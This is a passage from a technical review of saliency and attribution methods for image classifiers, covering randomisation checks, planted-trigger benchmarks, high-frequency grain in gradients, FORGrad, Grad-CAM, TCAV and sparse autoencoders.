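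They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, while maps from the random network covered both objects.

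These examples show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. They are compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, because a network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers, which would remove them from the map. Yona and Greenfeld did not test whether the method can distinguish the reasons for one class from those for another, which Nie and colleagues found it does poorly.

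*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* objects to randomising from the output down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in an image, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

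Strongly activated regions also tend to stay important. Suppose that every activation in a strong group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a weak group, and that random weights connect both groups to a unit in the next layer. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

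For $K = 5$ and groups of equal size, this is about 6 per cent. If the weak activations are 25 times as numerous, it rises to 25 per cent.

Skip connections preserve even more. In the paper's experiment, randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had barely changed, so a completely different attribution map would misrepresent it.

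These arguments explain why maps change little in the early steps of the test, but not the bone-age X-ray result, because that network had no trained layers left. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain that result, since an X-ray also shows little besides the object.

The paper also found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients on a faithfulness test. The test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. But blurring destroys edges, so a map that highlights the strongest edges will pick the patches that blurring damages most. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how much of guided backpropagation's advantage came from this effect.

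The paper accepts randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights, but rejects it as a way to rank methods. Recent work treats it similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one to complement other tests.

### Finding a planted trigger

Another way to test a map is to build a network whose reason for a decision is known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 to give a chosen wrong label whenever a certain patch appeared in the image. A smiley face, for example, produced the label "bullfrog". Each of the four patches caused the wrong label on at least 85 per cent of the images it was meant to affect. They blurred the patches' borders so that the network would not learn to detect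 a sharp outline. They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with patches and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

The first version of the work measured the average absolute difference between map and mask. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but most almost always lost to a blank map of zeros. Only occlusion, which covers one block of the image at a time and records how the output changes, frequently beat the blank map.

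A map can easily score worse than a blank one on this measure and still show the patch clearly. The patch covers 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so a blank map has a total error of 4,096. A map that gives every pixel on the patch 0.5 and every other pixel 0.05 has an error of 2,048 on the patch and 2,304 elsewhere. Its total error of 4,352 is worse than the blank map's, even though the patch is ten times as bright as the rest. The measure also favours faint maps over an edge detector, which marks strong edges all over the photograph.

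A later version used the correlation between map and mask instead, which would give the map in this example a perfect score of 1. It dropped the blank map, whose correlation is undefined, and added a second network, VGG-19. In this version, the edge detector was harder to beat, and only occlusion did so consistently. The plain gradient and four methods that alter the input did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues report no such advantage for the other ten methods, which include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, input times gradient and guided backpropagation.

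This is stronger evidence than visual resemblance, because the patch caused the label. It still underrates some methods. The network may rely on only part of the patch, such as the smiley's mouth, and a map that shows exactly that part correlates poorly with the full square. Occlusion works in blocks, so a square target favors it.

### Where the edges in a map come from

An edge may appear in an attribution map because the network's output depends on it, because the method multiplied its scores by the image, or because a convolutional network would produce it with almost any weights. The map's resemblance to an edge map is not enough to tell which cause applies. For instance, the edge alignment score in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) is high whenever a map's scores change at the edges of the image, regardless of the cause.

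Adebayo and colleagues tested for edges copied from the input by keeping the image and replacing the gradients with random numbers. Any outlines that remain come from multiplying by the image. One can test for edges produced by the architecture by omitting this multiplication and computing the map for a network in which every layer is random, including the lowest. If outlines appear with guided backpropagation but not with the plain gradient, that method's backward rule is needed to produce them.

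To show that a map reflects edges the network uses, we need two networks that are given the same image but have learned different things about its edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the second, half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

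The first group of networks relied on the watermark. They scored a random dog picture above a random cat picture with probability 0.92 when the watermark was informative, but 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both animals. A map that reflects this should highlight the watermark more in these networks than in the others, but maps from the five attribution methods tested barely did. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the watermark's relative score, while the kind of training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector. When Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, the watermark's score dropped substantially, as one would expect if multiplication had copied the watermark into the map.

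Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which hide differences in sign, and did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. The watermark also affected the networks trained without watermarks, whose score fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks. A network can depend on an edge without treating it as evidence for a class. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) similarly replaced a corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels and found that the gradient there was not zero, even though the corner contained no information about the class. Such a map correctly shows that the output is sensitive to those pixels, although they call it untruthful.

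When a network can't be retrained, the best available test is to remove what the map highlights and see whether the output changes more than it does when an edge detector chooses the same amount to remove. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a network that detects AI-generated photographs. It compares 17 maps, including an edge map and a blob in the centre of the image, with a random map. Twelve beat the random map on photographs with a local AI edit and eight did on fully generated ones, but the edge map and the central blob didn't beat it on either kind. The best maps came from methods that alter the image and measure the effect, and no variant of Grad-CAM beat the random map on both kinds of image. With an earlier detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat the random one.

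## Where high-frequency patterns in gradients come from

Edges explain only some of the high spatial frequencies in attribution maps. Plain gradient maps also have a fine grain that follows no outline in the photograph. This grain may be an artefact of the network's architecture, added whenever a gradient passes back through a layer that shrinks the feature maps, or it may correctly show how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the image. Filtering out the grain would repair the map in the first case but make it less accurate in the second.

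### How pooling and striding add grain

Max-pooling the activations 3, 5, 2 and 4 in windows of two keeps the 5 and the 4. If the logit is the sum of the pooled values, the backward pass gives the four positions derivatives of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Average-pooling, which replaces each window with its mean, would give every position a derivative of 0.5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
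| Activation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient through max-pooling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient through average-pooling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The max-pooling gradient alternates at every position, which is the highest spatial frequency the row can hold. In real feature maps, the largest number is sometimes on the left of its window and sometimes on the right, so the pattern is less regular but just as fine. With 2 by 2 windows, one position in four receives its window's entire gradient. If we split this gradient into each window's average and the departures from that average, the departures account for three quarters of the gradient's sum of squares.

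Striding can produce a similar pattern without any maximum. Suppose a filter three positions wide, with all weights equal to 1, moves two positions at a time, and the logit sums its outputs. Neighbouring patches overlap at one position, so the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. If the filter moved one position at a time, every position away from the ends would have a gradient of 3. In two dimensions, the alternation looks like a checkerboard.

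Neither pattern is a calculation error. In the row above, raising the 3 to 3.1 really does leave the logit unchanged.

### Following the gradient back through the layers

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, argue that downsampling is a main source of high-frequency patterns in gradients. They first measured the spatial frequencies in attribution maps, averaged over 1,000 images. Maps from methods that pass a gradient back to the pixels had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes, such as RISE and occlusion. Grad-CAM's maps were in between.

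That comparison alone doesn't show that the grain is an artefact. RISE and occlusion cover blocks many pixels wide, so their maps would be smooth even if the network's sensitivity varied from pixel to pixel.

When the gradient was measured layer by layer in a ResNet50, it had no strong high-frequency pattern in the last block of layers, nearest the output. A checkerboard pattern appeared after the gradient had passed back through a downsampling step. The share of high frequencies rose sharply at each downsampling step and stayed roughly level within each block. In VGG16, the convolutions between pooling layers smoothed the gradient slightly, but each pooling layer added high frequencies again.

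An untrained ResNet50 with random weights showed nearly the same profile, so the high-frequency patterns can appear without training. Replacing the downsampling steps with average-pooling reduced these patterns considerably.

Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the max-pooling and the strided convolutions in ResNet50, so that experiment can't separate the effect of taking a maximum from the effect of striding. A further test on VGG16 suggests that the stride matters. Max-pooling added less high-frequency content with a stride of one than with a stride of two, and a stride of four made little further difference. Some excess at the very highest frequencies remained even with average-pooling, and the researchers suspect that striding contributes to this too.

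### Predicting the output without the grain

A gradient should predict how the logit changes when the image changes slightly:

$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta$$

If the gradient's high frequencies are only noise, the prediction should be about as good without them. Muzellec and colleagues removed more and more of them by lowering the cut-off from 224, which leaves the gradient intact, to 5. The prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient, but it was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or its own values in shuffled order. On two other networks, they also tried smooth blobs in random places, which gave at least twice the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative.

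The four-activation example shows why this conclusion is too strong. If every activation rises by 0.1, the logit rises by 0.2, and both the alternating gradient and the even one predict this correctly. If the activations instead change by −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, the logit still rises by 0.2, which the alternating gradient predicts exactly, but the even gradient predicts no change. A smooth change in the image cannot show what the gradient's high frequencies contribute, so the result depends on the spatial pattern of $\delta$ as well as its size. The test shows that the gradient's low frequencies are informative, but it does not rule out that the high frequencies are informative too.

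### The FORGrad filter

Muzellec and colleagues used their finding to develop a method called FORGrad. It applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, removes every spatial frequency above a cut-off and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses this filtered gradient in place of the original. The extra computation is negligible.

To choose the cut-off, they tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness score, which they define as insertion minus deletion. They did this separately for each pair of network and method, then tested each chosen cut-off on 1,280 other photographs. The table gives the scores for ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT) before and after filtering. SquareGrad resembles SmoothGrad but averages the squares of the gradients.

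| Method | ResNet50, before | ResNet50, after | ViT, before | ViT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On ResNet50, filtering raised SmoothGrad's score above Grad-CAM's 0.31 and close to RISE's 0.41. Filtered SmoothGrad took 48 seconds for 100 images, while RISE took 626. But on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

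Testing on separate photographs protects against a cut-off that happens to suit particular images, but not against one that benefits from a quirk of the score, because the same score is used to choose the cut-off and evaluate the result. In a version of the test that filled removed pixels with random noise, filtering the plain gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. The gain came entirely from insertion, which tends to give spread-out maps better scores. The paper's statistical analysis shows the same pattern across methods and networks, with strong evidence that filtering changed the insertion score (Bayes factor 11.3) but much weaker evidence that it changed the deletion score (1.8).

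Muzellec and colleagues tested whether smoothness alone raises a map's faithfulness score. They scored random maps made of one smooth blob, then scored maps with the same pixel values scattered over the image. The blobs scored −0.02 and the scattered maps 0.04, so smoothness alone did not raise the score. But a blob in a random place usually misses the object, so the test doesn't show whether a map that is already roughly right scores better once it is smoother.

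*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) reports an experiment that left the SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet50 unchanged but modified the insertion test to restore a patch of 7 by 7 pixels around each selected pixel. SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.21 to 0.41, while the score of RISE, whose maps are already smooth, stayed at about 0.49. This suggests that the unfiltered SmoothGrad maps had already marked useful regions, but restoring isolated pixels had failed to show it. FORGrad's gain may have a similar cause.

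Filtering made little difference on another measure, μFidelity, which, like the fidelity measure of Kiourti and colleagues, checks the attribution scores against the effect of blanking out pixels. The plain gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues respond that μFidelity favours high-frequency maps, and their results on random maps support this, with scattered maps scoring 0.31 and blobs only 0.14. The scattered maps score so close to the plain gradient that μFidelity is a poor measure of either.

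The best cut-off also differed between methods on the same network, and often between the two measures. If the cut-off marked the frequency at which pooling noise begins, methods that use the same network's gradients should share it. For the plain gradient, filtering the finished map worked as well as filtering the gradient first, with a score of 0.28 either way. FORGrad produces maps that do better on insertion and takes little compute, but its success is weak evidence about where the high-frequency patterns come from.

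### Why differentiation amplifies fast changes

The alternative explanation starts from what a derivative does. Consider how the output depends on the brightness $x$ of a single pixel, and suppose it has a slow component and a fast one:

$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.01 \sin 100x, \qquad f'(x) = \cos x + \cos 100x$$

The fast component has 1 per cent of the slow component's amplitude and 100 times its frequency. Differentiation multiplies each component's amplitude by its frequency, so the two contribute equally to the gradient. A wiggle that is barely visible in the output can therefore make up half of the attribution score.

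It also makes the score unstable. At $x = 0$ the slope is 2. Brightening the pixel by 8 steps out of 255, the limit in the trailer-truck attack, reduces the slope to almost zero but raises the output by only 0.03. Curvature is again the cause, since the second derivative of the fast component is up to 100 times that of the slow one.

In this example, frequency means function frequency, which is how fast the output varies as a pixel's value changes. It does not refer to the pixel's position. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour describe the gradient as a high-pass filter in this sense, because it amplifies the parts of the function that vary fastest.

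SmoothGrad works in the opposite direction. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks each component by a factor that depends on its frequency $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(m(x+\varepsilon)\big)\big] = e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}\,\cos(mx)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, which is in the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the slow component keeps 99.5 per cent of its size and the fast one vanishes. Averaging over the noise acts as a low-pass filter. Together, differentiation and averaging multiply a component of frequency $m$ by $m\,e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is largest at $m = 1/\sigma$. A SmoothGrad map therefore mainly shows the function's components with frequencies around 10 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, and around 5 when $\sigma$ is 0.2.

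Changing the noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the output varies with one pixel at frequency 5 and with another at frequency 20, both with amplitude 1, and both slopes are at their peak. The scores are 5 and 20 without noise, but 4.4 and 2.7 with $\sigma = 0.1$. Neither ranking is wrong, but someone who adjusts the noise until the map looks sensible is also choosing which parts of the network's behaviour to show. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour suggest averaging over many noise levels instead of picking one.

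They also claim that averaging the squares of the gradients filters out fast components, but their derivation is wrong. SmoothGrad removes the fast slope because its positive and negative values cancel in the average. The squared slope is never negative, so it doesn't cancel, and the average of $\cos^2 100x$ stays at about one half with any substantial amount of noise. The proof replaces the average of the squared gradients with the square of a smoothed gradient, which is a different quantity.

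Squared maps still do well on the usual tests. On a vision transformer, squaring raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.23 to 0.38 and left deletion at 0.21. Part of that gain may come from ignoring the sign, since pixels in the unsquared maps were ranked by signed value. On ResNet50, SquareGrad scored 0.36 with or without FORGrad, so a map can evidently keep the function's high-frequency components and still score well.

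### From fast changes to grain in the map

How quickly a model's output varies with pixel values (function frequency) doesn't by itself determine how grainy its gradient map is (spatial frequency), so connecting the two takes a further argument. If the output depends only on the image's average brightness, every pixel has the same derivative and the map is uniform, however erratically the output varies with brightness. A linear classifier with speckled weights has a speckled map, even though its output changes at a constant rate.

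Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for these patterns in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Their theorem applies to data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Informally, the power of the network's function at very high function frequencies falls off at the same rate as the power of its gradient map at very high spatial frequencies, so a function that changes more abruptly has a grainier map.

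The proof treats the trained network as a sum of bumps, one centred on each training image. For ReLU networks, earlier theory suggests a bump with a sharp peak, like $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the explained image and the training image. $\Delta$ changes gradually along a row of pixels because both images do. Wherever $\Delta$ crosses zero, the slope of a sharp bump jumps from one sign to the other, whereas the slope of a rounded bump, such as $e^{-\Delta^2}$, changes smoothly.

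| Difference $\Delta$ along the row | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sharp bump | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| Slope of the rounded bump | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

The sharp bump's slope changes by 1.8 between the third and fourth pixels, compared with 0.4 for the rounded bump. A jump in slope between neighbouring pixels adds high spatial frequencies to the map.

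The table and the proof both apply the bump to each pixel separately, which weakens the argument, because the bumps in the underlying theory depend on the overall distance between two whole images, $\|x - x_t\|$. The gradient of $e^{-\|x - x_t\|}$ is a multiple of the difference image $x - x_t$, which passes through zero without a jump. The argument therefore shows one way an abrupt function could produce a grainy map, but it doesn't prove that a real network's map must be grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution about the theory of bumps, and the case for their explanation depends on experiments.

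To measure grain, they define the expected frequency of a map:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, P(\omega)\, d\omega$$

$P(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, computed after replacing the scores with their ranks. A map with 80 per cent of its power at 5 cycles per image and 20 per cent at 100 would have an expected frequency of 24. The published values are on an arbitrary scale, so they are useful only for comparison.

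Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on four image datasets, changing only the activation function. They used softplus and varied $\beta$ to take the function from very rounded to almost a ReLU. The expected frequency of the plain gradient map rose with $\beta$ on all four datasets. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202, almost half lower, with $\beta = 0.9$. Pooling and striding can't explain this difference, because they were the same in every network.

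Training on Imagenette stopped at 60 per cent accuracy so that the networks being compared performed equally well. With longer training, the trend was less clear and the smoother networks were less accurate. The abrupt changes that produce grain therefore seem to help networks classify images.

Batch normalisation also added a good deal of high-frequency power, and skip connections added a little. Going from four to seven layers made hardly any difference. This is consistent with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that gradients become less alike as layers are added, because they compared gradients at different inputs rather than neighbouring pixels of one map.

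### The explanation gap

If the grain reflects the network's real behaviour, a method that smooths it away is explaining a different, smoother function. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy the explanation gap. For a network $f$ and the smoother function $\tilde{f}$ that the method implicitly explains, they define it as

$$G(f,\tilde{f}) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x)\big\|^2\, dx$$

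For most methods, $\tilde{f}$ cannot be written down, so the proxy for the gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the plain gradient. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

| | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
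| Gap for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap for Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM had the largest gap of all the methods on ResNet50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but SmoothGrad's gap was slightly larger than Grad-CAM's on the small ReLU network. For ResNet50, the published paper gives Grad-CAM's expected frequency as 0.133, which is consistent with a gap of 0.130 from 0.263. The preprint gives 1.133, evidently a misprint.

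The softplus network's gradients had little graininess left for SmoothGrad to remove. Mehrpanah and colleagues see this as the main advantage of training a smoother network, because its plain gradient is less grainy and can serve as the explanation without being smoothed first.

However, this proxy is a poor measure of faithfulness. If an attack moves the highlight from the truck to the cloud without changing its shape, the map's spatial frequencies stay the same, so the gap between the two maps is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this insensitivity to position an advantage, but users mostly want to know where the highlight is.

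A large gap can also be harmless. In ResNet50, Grad-CAM usually computes its map on a 7 by 7 grid and then enlarges it, so the map can hold only about three cycles per image, whatever the network computes. The grid size accounts for almost all of the large gap between this map and the pixel gradient. Grad-CAM was never meant to estimate the pixel gradient, so the gap does not prove that it misdescribes the late layer. The gap does show that a smooth Grad-CAM map is not evidence that the network responds smoothly to individual pixels.

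### Whether the two explanations conflict

The maximum of two numbers can be written with a ReLU:

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

Max-pooling therefore has the same sharp corner as a ReLU, and its effect on the gradient is partly an example of the abrupt changes that Mehrpanah and colleagues describe. The untrained ResNet50 also fits this explanation. The grain in its gradients can't reflect anything learned, but it correctly describes the function that the random weights compute.

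Striding, by contrast, is linear, so abrupt changes in slope cannot explain the gradient that alternates between 2 and 1. But softplus networks with the same layers had much less grain, which downsampling cannot explain. Both sources therefore appear to be real, but neither paper varied pooling and activation functions together to measure how much each contributes.

In some of the spectra that Mehrpanah and colleagues plot, power rises again at the highest spatial frequencies. They suspect that this is because the networks rely on the edges of objects. A competing explanation is that downsampling produces an alternating pattern, which would put power at the same frequencies.

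Researchers disagree mainly about whether to remove the high-frequency grain, and the answer depends on what the map is for. If we add a faint pattern of some spatial frequency to an image, the logit changes in proportion to the gradient's strength at that frequency. The grain therefore describes a real sensitivity to fine patterns, which an attacker can use. But ordinary photographs contain little power at high frequencies. If a photograph's high-frequency component is 1 per cent as strong as its low-frequency one, and the gradient is equally strong at both frequencies, the high frequency contributes about 1 per cent as much to the logit in the linear approximation. A filtered map may therefore be better for finding what in a photograph led to its label, but worse for finding which small changes would alter the output.

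In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, an early paper marked as work in progress, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how much networks use fine patterns. They removed one spatial frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and recorded how much the logit changed. The lowest frequency mattered most, but an ordinary ResNet-50 also depended on middle and high ones. Adversarially trained versions depended mainly on low ones, which fits the finding that adversarial training makes gradient maps clearer. Because the experiment removed content that was in the images, it measured contribution and not just sensitivity. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have no frequencies above 16 cycles per image. In an image enlarged to 224 pixels, the finest of these patterns would repeat every 14 pixels, which is far coarser than the grain in an ImageNet gradient map.

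The same paper found that four kinds of attack on the label altered middle and high frequencies most. This result is less convincing, because the measure divides the change at each frequency by the amount of that frequency already in the image. Images contain little high-frequency power, so even equal changes at every frequency would look largest at the high end.

Some newer methods deliberately keep fine detail. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) perturb the low and high frequencies of the image separately before averaging gradients, and report an average gain of 13 per cent in insertion score over the method they modified. They control the frequencies in the perturbed images, whereas FORGrad removes frequencies from the gradient, so both approaches could be useful.

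### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which its later layers combine. Its gradients are less grainy than those of ResNet50, with an expected frequency of 0.222 for ViT-B/16 compared with 0.263 for ResNet50. SmoothGrad barely changes this frequency for the transformer. FORGrad also helps the transformer less. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the absence of max-pooling and striding.

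That is not quite accurate, because cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. The patches don't overlap, so the alternation of 2 and 1 can't arise. But the borders between patches could still leave a grid in the gradient, with 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. FORGrad nevertheless raised SmoothGrad's score on the transformer by about half, from 0.11 to 0.17. If Muzellec and colleagues are right that the transformer has no pooling artefacts, at least some of the filter's benefit must come from something other than removing them.

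The effect of the activation function doesn't carry over to transformers either. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother function common in transformers. Their theory predicts more grain with ReLU, but they measured an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, a small difference in the opposite direction. They suggest that the theory of sharp bumps, which comes from simpler networks, may not describe transformers. Muzellec and colleagues propose measuring how attention and normalisation layers change the spatial frequencies of a gradient, as they did for pooling.

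## Explanations built from intermediate layers, and the argument for them

Smoothing, filtering and retraining are all ways to improve pixel attribution maps. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) doubted that pixels are the right things to score. What a pixel means depends on the pixels around it, since the same dark value can belong to a nostril or a tyre. Changing the brightness or contrast of a photograph changes nearly every pixel value but hardly changes what the photograph shows. A single colour value is also very far from a concept such as "labrador retriever". They asked whether a "floppy ear" detected at a certain position mattered to that label, rather than whether a pixel's colour did.

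The complaint about brightness applies to some pixel methods more than others. In a linear model, for example, brightening the image changes the input-times-gradient map but not the gradient map. The other two complaints apply to any map of pixels. The "floppy ear" example comes from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that Olah and colleagues chose because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so such detectors may be harder to find in other networks.

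### Scoring activations instead of pixels

To explain a decision through a layer, we split the network in two at that layer. The lower part turns the image $x$ into the layer's activations $A$, and the upper part $u$ turns the activations into a logit:

$$S_c(x) = u_c\big(A(x)\big)$$

The activations form a block with two axes for position and one for the channel. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the block has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 activations. Olah and colleagues multiply each activation by the derivative of the logit with respect to it, which is input times gradient with the layer in place of the image. Summing the products at each position gives a heatmap, while summing them within each channel gives a channel attribution, which shows how much each detector contributed to the label.

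Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one that responds to floppy ears and one that responds to wheels, and we want to explain the logit for "labrador retriever".

| Position | Ear activation | Ear derivative | Wheel activation | Wheel derivative | Sum of products | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
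| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The heatmap, in the sixth column, is brightest at the top left, but it doesn't show what the network detected there. The channel attributions are 2.0 for ears and −1.4 for wheels, with no locations. Both sets of scores add up to 0.6. Listing every product would keep both the features and their locations, but 100,352 scores are too many to read.

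Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, averages the derivatives over all positions before multiplying. With $Z$ positions, channel $k$ gets a weight $\alpha_k$, and the map $L$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is a weighted sum of the feature maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

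In the example, the ear channel has a weight of 0.5 and the wheel channel −0.2. The top left scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The bottom right would score −0.8, but the ReLU sets it to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the class. Without this step, the maps located objects less well. The program then enlarges the small map to the image's size by interpolating between neighbouring scores.

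Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it combines high-level content with some information about position, which the later fully connected layers lose. Maps from earlier layers of a residual network distinguished the classes less well. They also located objects in ImageNet photographs by drawing boxes around the brightest region of the map. With VGG-16, the error rate was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent for boxes based on the pixel gradient, counting misclassified images as errors.

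Olah and colleagues wanted an explanation more detailed than one heatmap but more compact than thousands of scores. They flattened the block of activations into a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate it as the product of two much smaller matrices without negative entries. One matrix lists groups of channels that tend to be active together, and the other shows where each group is active. A labrador photograph might give one group for the ears and another for the fur, each with its own heatmap and its own contribution to the logit.

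The groups depend on what is factorised. Factorising the activations shows what the network detected, factorising the gradients shows what would change its output, and factorising their products shows what led to the present output. The groups are also specific to one image, so they have to be recomputed for each new one.

### Directions for concepts that people choose

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user decide what the units of the explanation should be. In their method, TCAV, someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The lower part of the network turns both sets into activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The vector $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side, then stands for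 "striped". The derivative of the zebra logit along that direction is

$$D_v(x) = \nabla u_c\big(A(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $D_v$ is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit in 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8.

A classifier trained to separate any two sets of pictures gives some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras.

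A TCAV score describes a class rather than an image. If it averages over 100 photographs, an attack on one of them can change it by at most 0.01. Averaging would give this stability at any layer, so it is weak evidence that intermediate features are stable. The score also depends only on the sign of $D_v$, not its size. When only linear steps follow the chosen layer, $D_v$ is the same for every image, so each trained direction gets a score of exactly 0 or 1.

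### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that concepts have to share them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that learns to copy the activations $a$ at one position through a wider layer $z$ in which few units are active:

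$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d\, z + b$$

Training minimises $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term pushes $\hat{a}$ towards $a$, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the layer.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Early features mostly responded to colours and lines, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. One feature responded to the foreheads of various animals.

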